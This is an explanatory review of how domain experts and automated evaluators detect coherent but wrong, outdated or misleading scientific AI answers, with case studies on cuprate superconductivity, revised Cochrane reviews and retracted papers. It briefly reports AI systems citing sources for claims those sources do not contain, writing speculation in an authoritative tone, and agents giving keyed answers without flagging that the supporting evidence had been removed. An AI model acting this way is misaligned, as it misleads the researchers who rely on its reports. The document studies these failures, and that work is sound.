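# How well domain experts detect coherent but wrong, outdated or misleading answers in scientific AI outputs

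## How a scientific answer can be coherent and still wrong

Large language models are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to generate new text. Scientists now use them to answer technical questions, review literature, make predictions and draft whole papers, and somebody has to check the results. The natural choice is a domain expert, meaning someone who does research in the output's specific subfield, not just someone with scientific training. Because these experts are scarce and slow, developers mostly rely on automated evaluators, which are procedures that grade an output without a person.

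Experts and automated evaluators can both find some mistakes easily. A careful reader from any field will notice a sum that doesn't add up or a conclusion that contradicts the abstract. Errors are harder to find in an output that reads well throughout but still misleads the reader. Whether experts find these errors is a separate question from whether automated evaluators miss them, though people often conflate the two.

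### Three kinds of error

A coherent error is a wrong claim in an internally consistent output, so reading the output alone doesn't reveal the mistake. For example, an answer might use the ideal gas law to calculate how much hydrogen fits in a tank at 700 bar. Every unit could be correct, but hydrogen departs far from that law at such a pressure. *Toward Evaluation Frameworks for Multi-Agent Scientific AI Systems* (2026), a proposal for testing AI systems in physics, recommends planting such errors in published papers so that the algebra still works but the physics is wrong, for instance because a formula is used outside the range where it holds.

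Outdated reasoning relies on a finding or view that the field has since revised or dropped. For example, an answer might blame a stomach ulcer on stress and prescribe rest, although doctors long ago traced most ulcers to a bacterium or to painkillers. Another might base an argument about copper-oxide superconductors on early evidence for s-wave pairing, a form of electron pairing that most physicists have since ruled out in those materials.

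A statement is misleading by omission when it is true but leads to a wrong conclusion because it leaves out needed context. For example, an answer might correctly report that patients on a drug lived four months longer than patients off it, but omit that doctors gave the drug only to the fitter patients.

These kinds of flaw overlap, since an outdated argument can be coherent. Experts also agree on some kinds more readily than others. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people with relevant expertise read 452 AI-written arguments and mark each sentence that was illogical, seemed untrue, or seemed true but misleading. In the surgical part, two doctors both objected to 598 sentences, and only one of the two objected to another 479.

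### What each automated evaluator works from

Answer matching compares only the final answer with a key, so it does not check how the answer was reached. Recchia and colleagues assembled 95 mathematics and science solutions with deliberate errors, but four still reached the right result by coincidence, and answer matching would mark all four correct. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) reports a subtler failure. One task gave AI agents a file of gene-activity data and asked which gene had been used to identify a type of cell in human hamstring tendon. After the researchers removed the evidence for the keyed answer from the file, two runs of GPT-5.6-Terra still gave that answer without flagging a problem, and answer matching would count both as correct.

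An AI judge is a language model that scores another system's output. Some judges are given very little information. One prompt in *VerifyBench* (2025) contains only a mathematics problem and a proposed solution, and the judge must answer yes or no. Developers often add a reference answer or a rubric, which is a written list of criteria that are each scored separately. A rubric gives the judge some of its writer's knowledge, but only what the writer thought to include. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, compared rubric verdicts with those of experts. The two agreed in all 41 cases on whether a submission had followed the direction set for it. The rubrics covered an average of 89% of the experts' criticisms of each paper's scientific quality and impact, but only 75% of the criticisms from all papers combined, because the criticisms they missed were mostly of papers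 that experts had criticized the most.

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a research paper and writes criticisms of it, as a peer reviewer would. It relies on the manuscript and what it learned in training, plus search results if the developer allows searching. Researchers commonly test AI reviewers by planting errors in papers. In *FLAWS* (2025), human annotators confirmed that 53 of 59 errors inserted by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 57 of 59 inserted by GPT-5, were valid scientific errors. Planting errors gives the tester a known target, but *Toward Evaluation Frameworks* points out that when a reviewer finds a genuine mistake nobody planted, the test counts it as a false alarm.

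A code test runs a program on inputs whose correct outputs are known. Recchia and colleagues confirmed planted bugs this way, keeping a corrupted program only if it failed the original test cases. Such a test checks what the program does on those inputs, but not whether its analysis makes sense for the scientific question.

A proof checker such as Lean takes a theorem and a proof, both written in a formal language, and verifies that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. This check is about as reliable as any in science. But it doesn't test whether the formal statement matches the theorem the mathematician meant to prove, so a valid proof of a slightly different statement will pass.

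### Why an error that contradicts nothing gives no signal

A checker who has nothing else to compare an output with can only compare its parts with each other. In a coherent but wrong answer those parts agree, so the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

Developers have tried to get round this by asking a model the same question several times, or measuring the probabilities behind its words, and treating an unstable answer as a warning. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, show where this works and where it fails with a question about a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease. One version of Llama 3 changed its answer when the researchers shuffled the options, while another always chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy. Repeating the question exposes the first model's error but makes the second's look like knowledge. Across 16 models, the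 warning scores from four detection methods separated stable answers from unstable ones more reliably than right answers from wrong ones. The tests used older open models and multiple-choice questions, but the same limitation should apply more widely, because these methods can measure only stability unless they draw on outside knowledge.

*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls a wrong answer "stubborn" if the model repeats it every time. Popular misconceptions are a good source of such answers. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on questions that people commonly get wrong. This method samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures the spread. Given one right and one wrong answer, it would rate the wrong one as less certain about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

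The obvious remedy is to check answers against outside knowledge. *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a survey of detection methods, sets retrieval-based checks apart because they compare answers with external sources. But the sources may share the error. In *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026) studied numbers that software had extracted from materials-science papers. They warn that a wrong value copied from paper to paper can become the majority, so that a vote among sources favours it. Checks based on physical laws are less vulnerable to this problem. Of 112 extracted values that the team's software had accepted from three papers, 30 were defective. Simple checks, chiefly rules about which values a crystal's symmetry permits, caught 21 of those. Automation can therefore catch a coherent error if somebody has first written down the relevant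 fact in a form the checker can use.

Even when given a reference answer, an evaluator may not use it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and asked AI judges to grade strictly by the reference supplied. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, and it often rejected answers that matched the reference. Asking it to reason step by step made the drop larger. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so not every judge has this weakness. The replacements were artificial, and many were absurd. Still, judges strayed from the reference more on long-settled facts than on fast-changing ones, which suggests that an older judge might keep grading by the textbook after the field has corrected it.

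### What an expert may know that the text leaves out

Experts can compare an answer with knowledge that other readers lack. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), a study of researchers testing a question-answering system for scholarly literature, one participant noticed a contradiction that nothing in the answer hinted at. Seeing it required knowing that two particular states exclude each other.

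Some of this knowledge is public but scattered. A later paper may have revised a result without any notice being added to the earlier one, but people who work on the question will remember. Other knowledge is rarely published. A laboratory may distrust a measuring technique because it gives different values on humid days, and say so at conferences but never in an article. Groups also try approaches, fail, and move on without publishing, so a proposal may seem new to someone who knows only the literature even though another researcher has already spent a year on it.

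Experts do not always use the knowledge they have. Only one of ten experts in *An Expert Schema* set out to check whether citations were correct; others came across bad ones by accident. Academic training also does little to help evaluators who lack knowledge of the specific topic. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) asked three academics in communication science to assess chatbot answers on general topics. One question concerned a UNESCO charter that does not exist. Google's Gemini correctly said so, but then listed changes that UNESCO had supposedly made in the field. The researchers judged that list misleading speculation, but none of the three evaluators reported it. The sample is too small to prove much, but it illustrates why the definition of a domain expert has to be narrow.

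### Detection rate and precision

Two figures describe how well a checker, human or automated, finds errors. The detection rate, also called recall, is the share of real errors that the checker flags. Precision is the share of its flags that point to real errors.

If 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and a checker flags 15 of the wrong ones and 8 of the sound ones, its detection rate is 75% (15 of 20 wrong answers). Its precision is 65% (15 of 23 flags).

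Precision depends heavily on how common errors are. If the same checker reviews 1,000 answers, 20 of them wrong, and still flags one in ten sound answers, it catches 15 errors but also flags 98 sound answers, so its precision drops to 13%. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, shows a similar pattern. Domain experts judged the flags that an automated check had put on individual calculation steps. Overall, 64% of the flags marked a real error, compared with 7 of 15 in answers whose final result was correct.

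Experts can also correctly identify an answer as wrong but be mistaken about why. Recchia and colleagues showed programmers arguments that reached the wrong conclusion about whether a piece of code worked. The programmers recognised 92% of these arguments as wrong, but their account of what was wrong matched the reference account in only 60% of cases. The paper calls the 92% detection rate specificity because it treats a correct answer as the positive case. An AI model decided whether the accounts matched, so some of the gap may come from it counting different but fair descriptions of the same fault as mismatches.

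### Agreement between experts

Both figures assume that somebody knows which answers are wrong. Usually that somebody is another expert, and it matters how often two experts who judge the same item independently give the same verdict. Raw percentages flatter them, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time whatever they think of the difficult items. Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1 both correct for this, with the same formula:

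(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

They differ in how they estimate chance. Suppose two experts judge 100 answers, nearly all of them sound.

| | Expert B passes | Expert B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A passes | 85 | 7 | 92 |
| Expert A fails | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Total | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The two experts agree on 86 items. Kappa compares this with the agreement expected if each expert gave verdicts at random, at their usual pass rate of 92%. Both would then pass an item with probability 0.92 × 0.92 and both would fail it with probability 0.08 × 0.08, for a chance agreement of 0.853. The observed agreement of 0.86 is barely higher, so kappa is about 0.05.

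AC1 assumes that raters guess only when they are unsure. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013) gives its chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of passes. Here that is 2 × 0.92 × 0.08, or 0.147, so AC1 is about 0.84. If the experts had agreed on 43 passes and 43 failures and split evenly on the other 14, kappa and AC1 would both be 0.72.

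The same thing happens with real data. Wongpakaran and colleagues, who include Gwet, report that two clinicians diagnosing antisocial personality disorder agreed on 89% of 19 patients, with a kappa of 0.441 and an AC1 of 0.870. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, this gap between kappa and raw agreement tends to appear once one verdict covers more than about 60% of items.

Wongpakaran and colleagues recommend AC1 on these grounds, but *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites the objection that AC1 uses a different model of chance and so measures something else. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* adds that the usual verbal scale for kappa, from "slight" to "almost perfect", does not apply to AC1. The low kappa in the table is useful for studying error detection, because it reflects how little the experts agreed on which answers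 were wrong, even though they agreed on which were sound. Of the 15 answers that at least one expert failed, both failed only one.

### The same-output test

Experts catching an error shows that automated evaluation missed it only if both checked the same output. If no automated evaluator checked the answer, whether it would have missed the error is untested. If one checked a different batch of answers, the difference in results may come from the batch.

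Medicine has long had trouble comparing diagnostic tests on the same basis. Leeflang and Reitsma (2018), in *Systematic reviews and meta-analyses addressing comparative test accuracy questions*, argue that a comparison of two tests should ideally use the same patients and the same reference standard. Such direct comparisons are often scarce. Of 52 comparative reviews in the Cochrane Library, a collection of medical evidence reviews, only 22 included more than three studies that compared the tests directly. For AI outputs, the reference standard is an agreed account of which claims are wrong, and both the expert's and the evaluator's judgments have to be checked against it.

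Leeflang and Reitsma add that even a shared set of patients can mislead if the patients were selected in an unusual way. Recchia and colleagues built half of their programming set from 325 buggy solutions that an early version of GPT-4 had already failed to flag, so programmers who beat that version on those solutions would have shown very little.

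## Superconductivity specialists grading AI answers about their field

A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, usually only near absolute zero. In 1986 physicists discovered that some ceramics containing copper and oxygen, now called cuprates, do so at much higher temperatures. They have since published thousands of experiments on cuprates without agreeing on why these materials superconduct. Some early results still matter and others turned out to be misleading, and newcomers need years to learn which are which.

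Guo, Tikhanovskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM World Models*, tested six AI systems on 67 questions about cuprates. A panel of twelve cuprate specialists wrote the questions, and members of the panel graded the answers without knowing which system had produced each one.

### How the test worked

The panel recommended 15 review articles. The team gathered the papers those reviews cite and, because the newest review dated from 2020, added 28 recent experimental papers, for a total of 3,279. A language model then sorted them into theory and experiment by title and abstract, and the team kept the 1,726 experimental papers.

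Two of the six systems answered from this collection. One was NotebookLM, a Google product that answers questions from documents its user supplies, and the other was built by the team. The team's system splits each paper into passages, converts each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, then writes an answer from those passages, and a similar search selects five figures to go with it. The other four systems, ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Perplexity, Claude 3.5 and Gemini Advanced Pro 1.5, relied on their training and on web searches.

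The graders gave each answer 0 (bad), 1 (ok) or 2 (good) on these criteria:

- balanced perspective: the answer presents the competing views where specialists disagree;
- factually comprehensive: it leaves out no known experimental facts;
- succinctness: it is brief and clear, and does not ramble or repeat itself;
- supported by evidence: it rests on trustworthy experiments and cites them responsibly;
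- relevance of images: it shows plots of experimental data that support its claims.

Nine experts graded the first four criteria, each taking some of the questions. Two graded the images, which only Perplexity and the custom system produced consistently. To keep the comparison fair, the team counted a score only if the same expert had graded every system on that question and criterion. Graders could also write comments.

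None of the criteria directly covers whether a statement is false or out of date. An answer with one wrong sentence could still earn full marks for balance and brevity, so the errors that specialists noticed appear mainly in their comments, and the scores can't be turned into a detection rate. Guo and colleagues also report no measure of agreement between the experts.

### The scores

NotebookLM ranked first for balance, comprehensiveness and evidence. Guo and colleagues plot the average scores as bars, and *Testing LLMs on superconductivity research questions* (Venugopalan and Kim, 2026), a summary by two of the study's authors, describes the ranking. Gemini and the custom system were also in the top three for balance and comprehensiveness. The custom system scored higher than Perplexity on images because Perplexity often returned sketches or artistic renderings from presentations on the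 web.

The study's supplement reports tests of whether chance could explain the gaps between systems. The table gives the p-values for NotebookLM against each of the others. Each p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two systems were equally good.

| NotebookLM against | Balanced perspective | Factually comprehensive | Succinctness | Supported by evidence |
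|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| Perplexity | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.015 | 0.036 |
| Claude | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.011 | <0.001 |
| Gemini | <0.001 | 0.033 | 0.24 | 0.012 |
| Custom system | <0.001 | <0.001 | 0.25 | <0.001 |

The two accounts disagree about NotebookLM's succinctness. Guo and colleagues describe it as marginally better than the web-based systems, while Venugopalan and Kim call it the least succinct of the six. The second description fits better with the panel's complaint that NotebookLM sometimes went too far in presenting competing viewpoints.

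Guo and colleagues conclude that answers improved when systems drew on the curated papers. This is plausible because the web-based systems often cited popular articles and unreviewed preprints, and sometimes theoretical papers that interpreted experiments speculatively. They could also access about twice as many theoretical papers as experimental ones, since all 1,553 theoretical papers were free to read but publishers' paywalls left only 765 of the 1,726 experimental papers open.

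The custom system had the same papers as NotebookLM but did much less well. Its comprehensiveness scores did not differ significantly from those of any web-based system. Its evidence scores did differ significantly from those of ChatGPT, Perplexity and Gemini, and NotebookLM led it far more clearly on evidence than it led those three. Since every system had the same number of grades, the simplest explanation is that the custom system scored below all three. Guo and colleagues blame its simple method of finding text. Access to good papers seems to help only if the system can find the right passages in them.

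NotebookLM's high score for balance may also partly reflect its instructions. The team told it to summarise the major points of view, prefer experimental sources and write for a reader with a PhD in physics. The team gave the custom system similar instructions, but reports giving the web-based systems only the question and a request for concise answers with experimental references.

### An outdated view of electron pairing

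The panel's clearest example of outdated reasoning concerns pairing symmetry. Electrons in a superconductor move in pairs, and physicists describe each pair with a function that has a size and a sign. Pairing symmetry is how this function varies with the electrons' direction of travel. In s-wave pairing, the simplest kind, the function has the same sign in every direction. In the d-wave pairing found in cuprates, it looks like a four-leaf clover whose leaves alternate between plus and minus, and it falls to zero along the lines between them. Knowing the symmetry helps physicists narrow down what could be holding the pairs together. For instance, strong repulsion between electrons on the same atom favours d-wave pairing.

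Most experiments can detect the size of the function but not its sign. One measures the penetration depth, which is how far a magnetic field reaches into the material. In an s-wave superconductor, breaking any pair takes a minimum amount of energy, so close to absolute zero few pairs break and the depth hardly changes with temperature. In a d-wave superconductor, some pairs break with almost no energy, so the depth keeps changing.

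Physicists make a cuprate superconduct by doping it, or altering its chemistry to remove or add electrons. By the late 1990s they had largely agreed that pairing is d-wave in the hole-doped cuprates, which have had electrons removed. The much smaller electron-doped group looked different. In their review *Progress and perspectives on the electron-doped cuprates*, Armitage, Fournier and Greene (2009) recount that in the early 1990s several teams measured the penetration depth of an electron-doped compound containing neodymium and found that it stayed flat at low temperatures, as in an s-wave superconductor.

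The neodymium had distorted the result because its ions are magnetic and their response grows stronger as the material cools. In 1996 J. R. Cooper proposed that this had masked the real change in penetration depth. Two teams tested the idea in 2000 by measuring a similar compound made with praseodymium, whose magnetism is much weaker. In that compound, the depth kept changing at low temperatures, as physicists expect of a d-wave superconductor with some impurities.

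An experiment that detects the sign gave stronger evidence in the same year. In *Phase-sensitive Evidence for d-wave Pairing Symmetry in Electron-doped Cuprate Superconductors*, Tsuei and Kirtley grew thin films across three crystals that met at a point. They angled the crystals so that a d-wave function would change sign an odd number of times around that point and fail to match up with itself. This mismatch causes a small spontaneous current, which produces half the normal unit of magnetic flux. An s-wave superconductor would produce none. In the neodymium compound they measured 0.47 units, with an error range of 0.33 to 0.65. Films in two other arrangements, designed to produce no mismatch, showed at most a few percent of that signal. The praseodymium compound also produced the half unit.

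Specialists changed their minds about electron-doped cuprates gradually. Skinta, Kim and Lemberger, in *Evidence for a Transition in the Pairing Symmetry of the Electron-Doped Cuprates*, argued that pairing changed from d-wave to s-wave as doping increased. In 2006, *s-Wave-Like excitation in the superconducting state of electron-doped cuprates with d-wave pairing* still described the data as controversial. Armitage and colleagues saw a consensus emerging for d-wave over most of the doping range, although some thin-film measurements still conflicted. Then Tsuei and Kirtley (2011), in *Half-Integer Flux Quantization in Unconventional Superconductors*, declared the debate settled for both groups of cuprates. They were hardly neutral, since their own experiments had done much to settle it, but Guo's panel takes the same view.

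### What NotebookLM did with the evidence

One of the 67 questions was about the pairing symmetry of cuprate superconductors. NotebookLM answered that the evidence strongly supports d-wave, which is right. It then listed s-wave pairing as a less common view that researchers had proposed for electron-doped cuprates on the basis of penetration depth. The panel marked this as an outdated view that later papers in the database had overturned.

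Guo and colleagues write that systems cited the early evidence without acknowledging the later work. That is slightly too harsh for this answer, because its next sentence mentions "other evidence" that some electron-doped materials have d-wave pairing. But the answer leaves out the order of events. It presents the two bodies of evidence side by side, as if they still competed, and attributes the disagreement to impurities, differences between materials and experimental technique. It doesn't mention the neodymium problem, and it ends its analysis by calling for more experiments to resolve the ambiguity.

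NotebookLM found the papers it needed, since its reference list includes both the experiment that Tsuei and Kirtley published in 2000 and their 2011 article declaring the debate over. It therefore failed after the search, by not recognizing that one source had superseded another. The measurements in the older papers were genuine and only their interpretation changed, and the papers carry no notice of this, as a retracted paper or a revised medical review would.

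The instruction to summarise different points of view may have made this worse, because a system searching for several views will also find overturned ones in older papers.

The panel also marked as false a sentence in the same answer that attributed a finding about one hole-doped cuprate partly to neutron scattering, which fires neutrons at a material to study its structure and magnetism. The panel objected that neutron scattering does not probe pairing symmetry and that none of the cited references mention the technique. The first objection is too sweeping. Armitage and colleagues include neutron scattering among the measurements they review as evidence on pairing symmetry, and Armitage is also an author of the Guo study. The second objection is more serious, because it means the answer credited its sources with something they don't contain. Two of the references were not about cuprates.

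None of these faults changes the answer's conclusion, so answer matching with "d-wave" as the key would have passed it.

### Missing evidence for a quantum critical point

Another question was about the evidence for a quantum critical point in cuprates. Most phase changes, such as melting, happen when the temperature changes. A quantum critical point is a phase change at absolute zero, which physicists reach by changing something else, in this case the doping. Its effects can extend to much higher temperatures, and some physicists think it explains the strange way cuprates conduct electricity when they are not superconducting.

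The panel listed ten lines of evidence that a full answer should include. Guo and colleagues judged that even the best answers covered only a small part of the list. Both NotebookLM and the custom system gave the two best-known items: electrical resistance that rises in direct proportion to temperature, from very low temperatures upward, and a peak in the heat capacity at a particular doping. Both also mentioned a change in the Hall coefficient, which indicates how many mobile charges a material has, but without the details the panel wanted: a peak in the Hall number at the lowest temperatures and a specific jump in the number of charge carriers.

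The other six items are largely absent from both answers:

- electrons that behave as if they were becoming much heavier, as seen in quantum oscillations (regular ripples in a material's properties as the magnetic field changes);
- a characteristic relation between frequency and temperature in how the material responds;
- a change from broken arcs to a complete Fermi surface, the boundary between filled and empty electron states;
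- X-ray measurements of the distance over which various kinds of order extend;
- kinks in ultrasound measurements;
- a large voltage produced by temperature differences at low temperatures.

Both answers do refer to changes in the Fermi surface, but neither mentions the arcs.

Some of the missing papers were in the database, but according to Guo and colleagues, the systems overlooked them because the papers never use the words "quantum critical point". A specialist knows that a kink in an ultrasound curve is relevant to the question even if the paper reporting it doesn't say so, but a system that selects passages by their resemblance to the question is likely to miss it.

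This fault is harder for a reader to notice than the pairing error, in which NotebookLM had the right papers but failed to put them in order. Each statement in a partial answer may be true, so a student would have no reason to suspect that the case for a quantum critical point rests on more than the answer describes. The panel could measure the gap because it had written down its list. An AI judge with the same list might also have found the gap, but nobody tried this.

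### Figures that the systems could not read

Specialists also check an author's interpretation against the data, in this field usually by looking at a plot. None of the systems could do this reliably. One question asked how large the vortices are in these superconductors. Vortices are small whirlpools of current that form where a magnetic field passes through the material. The panel wanted a 2002 image in which each vortex has a surprisingly wide halo, about 100 ångströms (10 nanometres) across by the image's scale bar. Two of the systems supplied images, but neither returned this one.

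The custom system chose figures mainly by their captions and showed no sign of understanding their content. Its text, like NotebookLM's, relied on what researchers had written about their results. This makes outdated reasoning more likely, because if researchers misinterpreted their data in an early paper, the systems will repeat the mistake.

### Speculation in an authoritative tone

The panel's overall opinion was mixed. The specialists were surprised by how competent the systems were and found many answers coherent and relevant. All six systems did well on questions with a definite numerical answer, such as the doping at which one cuprate's Fermi surface changes topology.

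The specialists were more worried about answers that mixed speculation with accepted findings. Guo and colleagues report that the systems "conflate speculative claims with accepted scientific consensus" and tend to write with authority, so even subtle inaccuracies can mislead people outside the field. They suggest that the cause is training on unvetted internet text. Venugopalan and Kim say the problem particularly affected the systems that used the open web.

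This is the specialists' shared impression, and the study does not count how many answers had the fault or how often it appeared in each system's answers. The pairing answer has the opposite fault, because NotebookLM, working only from curated papers, made a settled question look more open than it was. Both faults give the reader a wrong idea of how certain the field is, even if most of the individual statements are accurate.

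### Limits of the evaluation

The team compiled the answers in December 2024, and the experts graded them in early 2025. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation is out of date, and the models are now two years old. Before the paper was finished, some panel members had noticed that newer versions handled text better, though the team had the impression that these still could not retrieve data plots. The study graded only first replies, but several experts got better answers when they asked follow-up questions.

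Although the systems' names were hidden, an attentive grader could have guessed which was which, because NotebookLM set out its answers under numbered or named perspectives and only two systems regularly included images. This matters because Google employees helped write the study and three of the six systems were Google's. There is no evidence that this affected the grades.

Only people graded these answers, which is the study's main limitation for comparing experts with automated evaluators. The team used language models to sort papers and write answers, but neither the main text nor the supplement reports any automated grading. The study therefore provides no evidence that an AI judge would have missed the errors the specialists found.

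### Extracting a consensus from the literature

A newer study of much of the same field, *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026), examined the broader question of whether a language model could map what physicists have believed about the causes of high-temperature superconductivity and how those beliefs have changed.

They began with 179,538 publications on superconductivity from 1950 to 2025 and kept the most-cited tenth from each year, nearly 18,000 papers. Software grouped the abstracts by topic, and specialists refined the groups into nine possible mechanisms, such as vibrations of the crystal lattice or magnetic fluctuations. The specialists then gave GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, 25 worked examples, and it scored how strongly each paper supported each mechanism, from 0 (not relevant) to 5 (fully supportive). It gave 5,446 papers a score above zero for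 at least one mechanism.

The resulting history looks plausible. Lattice vibrations are the dominant explanation in the early decades, then lose support to several others after the discovery of cuprates. Support for one proposal, the spin liquid, declines in recent decades, which Cheng and colleagues say matches what specialists already knew. They also repeated the scoring on 50 randomly chosen papers with reworded instructions and abstracts, different amounts of randomness and different OpenAI models. The overall pattern persisted, and changing the model made the most difference.

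These repeat runs test whether the scores are stable, but stable scores can still be wrong, as Ganesh and colleagues showed with medical questions. Cheng and colleagues compared the broad patterns with established knowledge but report no blind test in which specialists scored the same papers. Pairing symmetry was not one of the nine categories, so the study did not test for the mistake that Guo's panel had found.

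Its method does take account of time, which NotebookLM failed to do. In one analysis, Cheng and colleagues adjusted each paper's original score, O, using this formula:

adjusted score = Z × O × C × average of e^(−0.05 × (2026 − t))

C is the paper's citation count, t is the year physicists introduced each technique the paper uses, and Z is a constant that sets the scale. A technique from 2016 counts about 4.5 times as much as one from 1986.

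This favours new techniques, but it does not detect whether a later paper has overturned a particular claim. Counting citations may even give refuted claims more weight, because physicists who refute a well-known paper usually cite it. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not distinguish supportive citations from critical ones, or findings from authors' interpretations of them.

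One result suggests that the adjustment can lead away from consensus. For superconductors made of a single element, such as lead, it shifted support from lattice vibrations, the textbook explanation, towards other mechanisms. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this could show researchers starting to reinterpret these materials. But the textbook explanation is among the most settled in the field, so the shift may just come from giving extra weight to newer techniques.

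The study therefore does not show whether current systems still present overturned findings as viable. It shows that newer models can trace broad changes of opinion when researchers supply the dates and citations and do the arithmetic separately. To answer a student's question, however, a system must recognise without such help that one paper has displaced another. The most direct test would be for specialists to grade new answers to the same 67 questions, but Venugopalan and Kim's March 2026 description of the project still reported only the answers from December 2024.

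## Revised medical evidence, retracted papers and fringe physics

NotebookLM treated s-wave pairing as still possible although the field had abandoned it, and the papers that proposed it carry no notice of the change. By contrast, medical reviewers publish dated updates when their conclusions change, and journals issue notices when they retract papers. A machine might be able to use these updates and notices to catch outdated claims without a specialist's help.

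### Medical questions whose answers changed

In Cochrane reviews, researchers gather the studies on a medical question, draw a conclusion, and revise it as new evidence arrives. *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025) used these revisions to find questions whose answers had changed.

They collected the abstracts of 16,501 Cochrane reviews published from 2000 to January 2024. GPT-4o-mini turned each review's objective into a question and its conclusion into one of three verdicts: supported, refuted or not enough information. Most of the reviews had never been updated, but 4,379 of them fell into 1,535 groups, each covering the same question at different times. The verdict changed in 512 groups. A physician and an author trained in biomedical engineering checked the verdicts for all 512 by hand, and these questions make up the MedChangeQA dataset.

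The team asked eight models the questions without giving them any documents. The newest model was from January 2025. The team scored the answers against the old verdicts and then against the latest ones, using F1, which combines precision and detection rate for each verdict, averaged across verdicts. Random guessing would score about 33 out of 100.

| Model | F1 against old verdicts | F1 against latest verdicts | Answers giving the old verdict |
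|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.1 | 31.1 | 39.4% |
| Mistral 24B | 33.9 | 33.7 | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.7 | 34.1 | 32.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 30.8 | 26.0 | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 40.6% |
| OLMo 2 13B | 29.3 | 33.2 | 32.0% |
| PMC-LLaMA 13B | 35.9 | 33.1 | 37.3% |
| BioMistral 7B | 36.3 | 35.3 | 37.1% |

Vladika and colleagues conclude that all eight models rely on outdated knowledge, but the scores mainly show that the models lacked knowledge of the current verdicts. A model guessing at random would give the old verdict a third of the time, and none of the eight gave it much more often than that. Also, the most common change was from "not enough information" to a definite verdict, so a model that simply tends to give definite verdicts would look more up to date than it is.

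Individual answers give clearer evidence. One question was whether probiotics reduce the risk of necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease, in very premature babies. A 2014 Cochrane review said they do and urged doctors to change their practice. The 2023 update judged the evidence too uncertain and called for more large trials. Mistral answered that probiotics can help and cited the 2014 review. The review is real and Mistral described it fairly, so a reader who looked it up would have found that it supported the answer.

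A later test gives stronger evidence that models' wrong answers tend to be outdated ones. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared successive versions of clinical guidelines and had a language model write 721 multiple-choice questions about the differences. Each question offered the current recommendation, the old one, two plausible recommendations found in neither version, and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the old one 15%, and the other two a combined 3%.

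GPT-5 was also poor at identifying when a recommendation had been in force. For guidelines with exactly two versions, the researchers asked it whether each statement was correct as of each year from 2000 to 2026. GPT-5 switched from the old statement to the new one at about the right time in fewer than 4% of cases. In most of the others, its answers changed back and forth between years.

### Outdated answer keys

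An answer key can go out of date as easily as a model. A key based on the 2014 probiotics review would reward answers that repeat the review and penalize answers that reflect its update. An AI judge that followed the key would make the same mistake. Checking the key against the review would not reveal the error, because the two match.

In the table, Llama 3.3 ranks last of the eight models when scored against the old verdicts, but second when scored against the latest ones. The scores are too close to chance to say which model is better, but the old verdicts would have misled a developer who used them to choose between the models.

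*When Benchmarks Age* (2025) found the same problem in tests of general knowledge. It checked the answer keys of older factual tests against current information from the web, and a considerable portion were outdated. Some newer models were wrongly penalized more because they more often gave up-to-date answers that didn't match the keys. Models that search the web are probably at even greater risk of this.

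MedChangeQA will have the same problem, since its "latest" verdicts stop at January 2024, though checking which Cochrane reviews have been updated since then could fix it.

### Whether models notice retractions

A retraction is more explicit than a revised review, and journals usually attach it to the paper itself. Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025), in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, tested whether GPT-4o-mini considered such notices. They chose 217 papers that had attracted wide attention online. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had corrections or had drawn serious criticism.

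The researchers gave the model each paper's title and abstract 30 times and asked it to rate the research quality. None of the 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. On a scale of one to four stars, 73% of the papers averaged above three, the level for internationally excellent work. The researchers also mistakenly submitted two retraction notices in place of abstracts, and the model gave these about one star. The model could apparently respond to a retraction notice in its prompt, even though it did not recall any retractions from memory.

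They then took 61 claims from the retracted papers and asked the model ten times whether each was true. About two-thirds of the replies were at least partly positive, and the model called the claim false in only 1%. For example, it endorsed the claim that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest known species of cheetah, although the only fossil of this species is a forgery and the paper was retracted in 2012. Only three of the 61 retractions came after the model's training data ended.

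A retracted claim may still be true, so the two-thirds figure isn't an error rate. The researchers left out papers retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations, but they say most of the remaining claims are hard to check without knowledge of the subject. A machine can use a retraction notice to identify a paper that no longer counts as evidence, but it may still take a specialist to decide whether other evidence supports the same claim.

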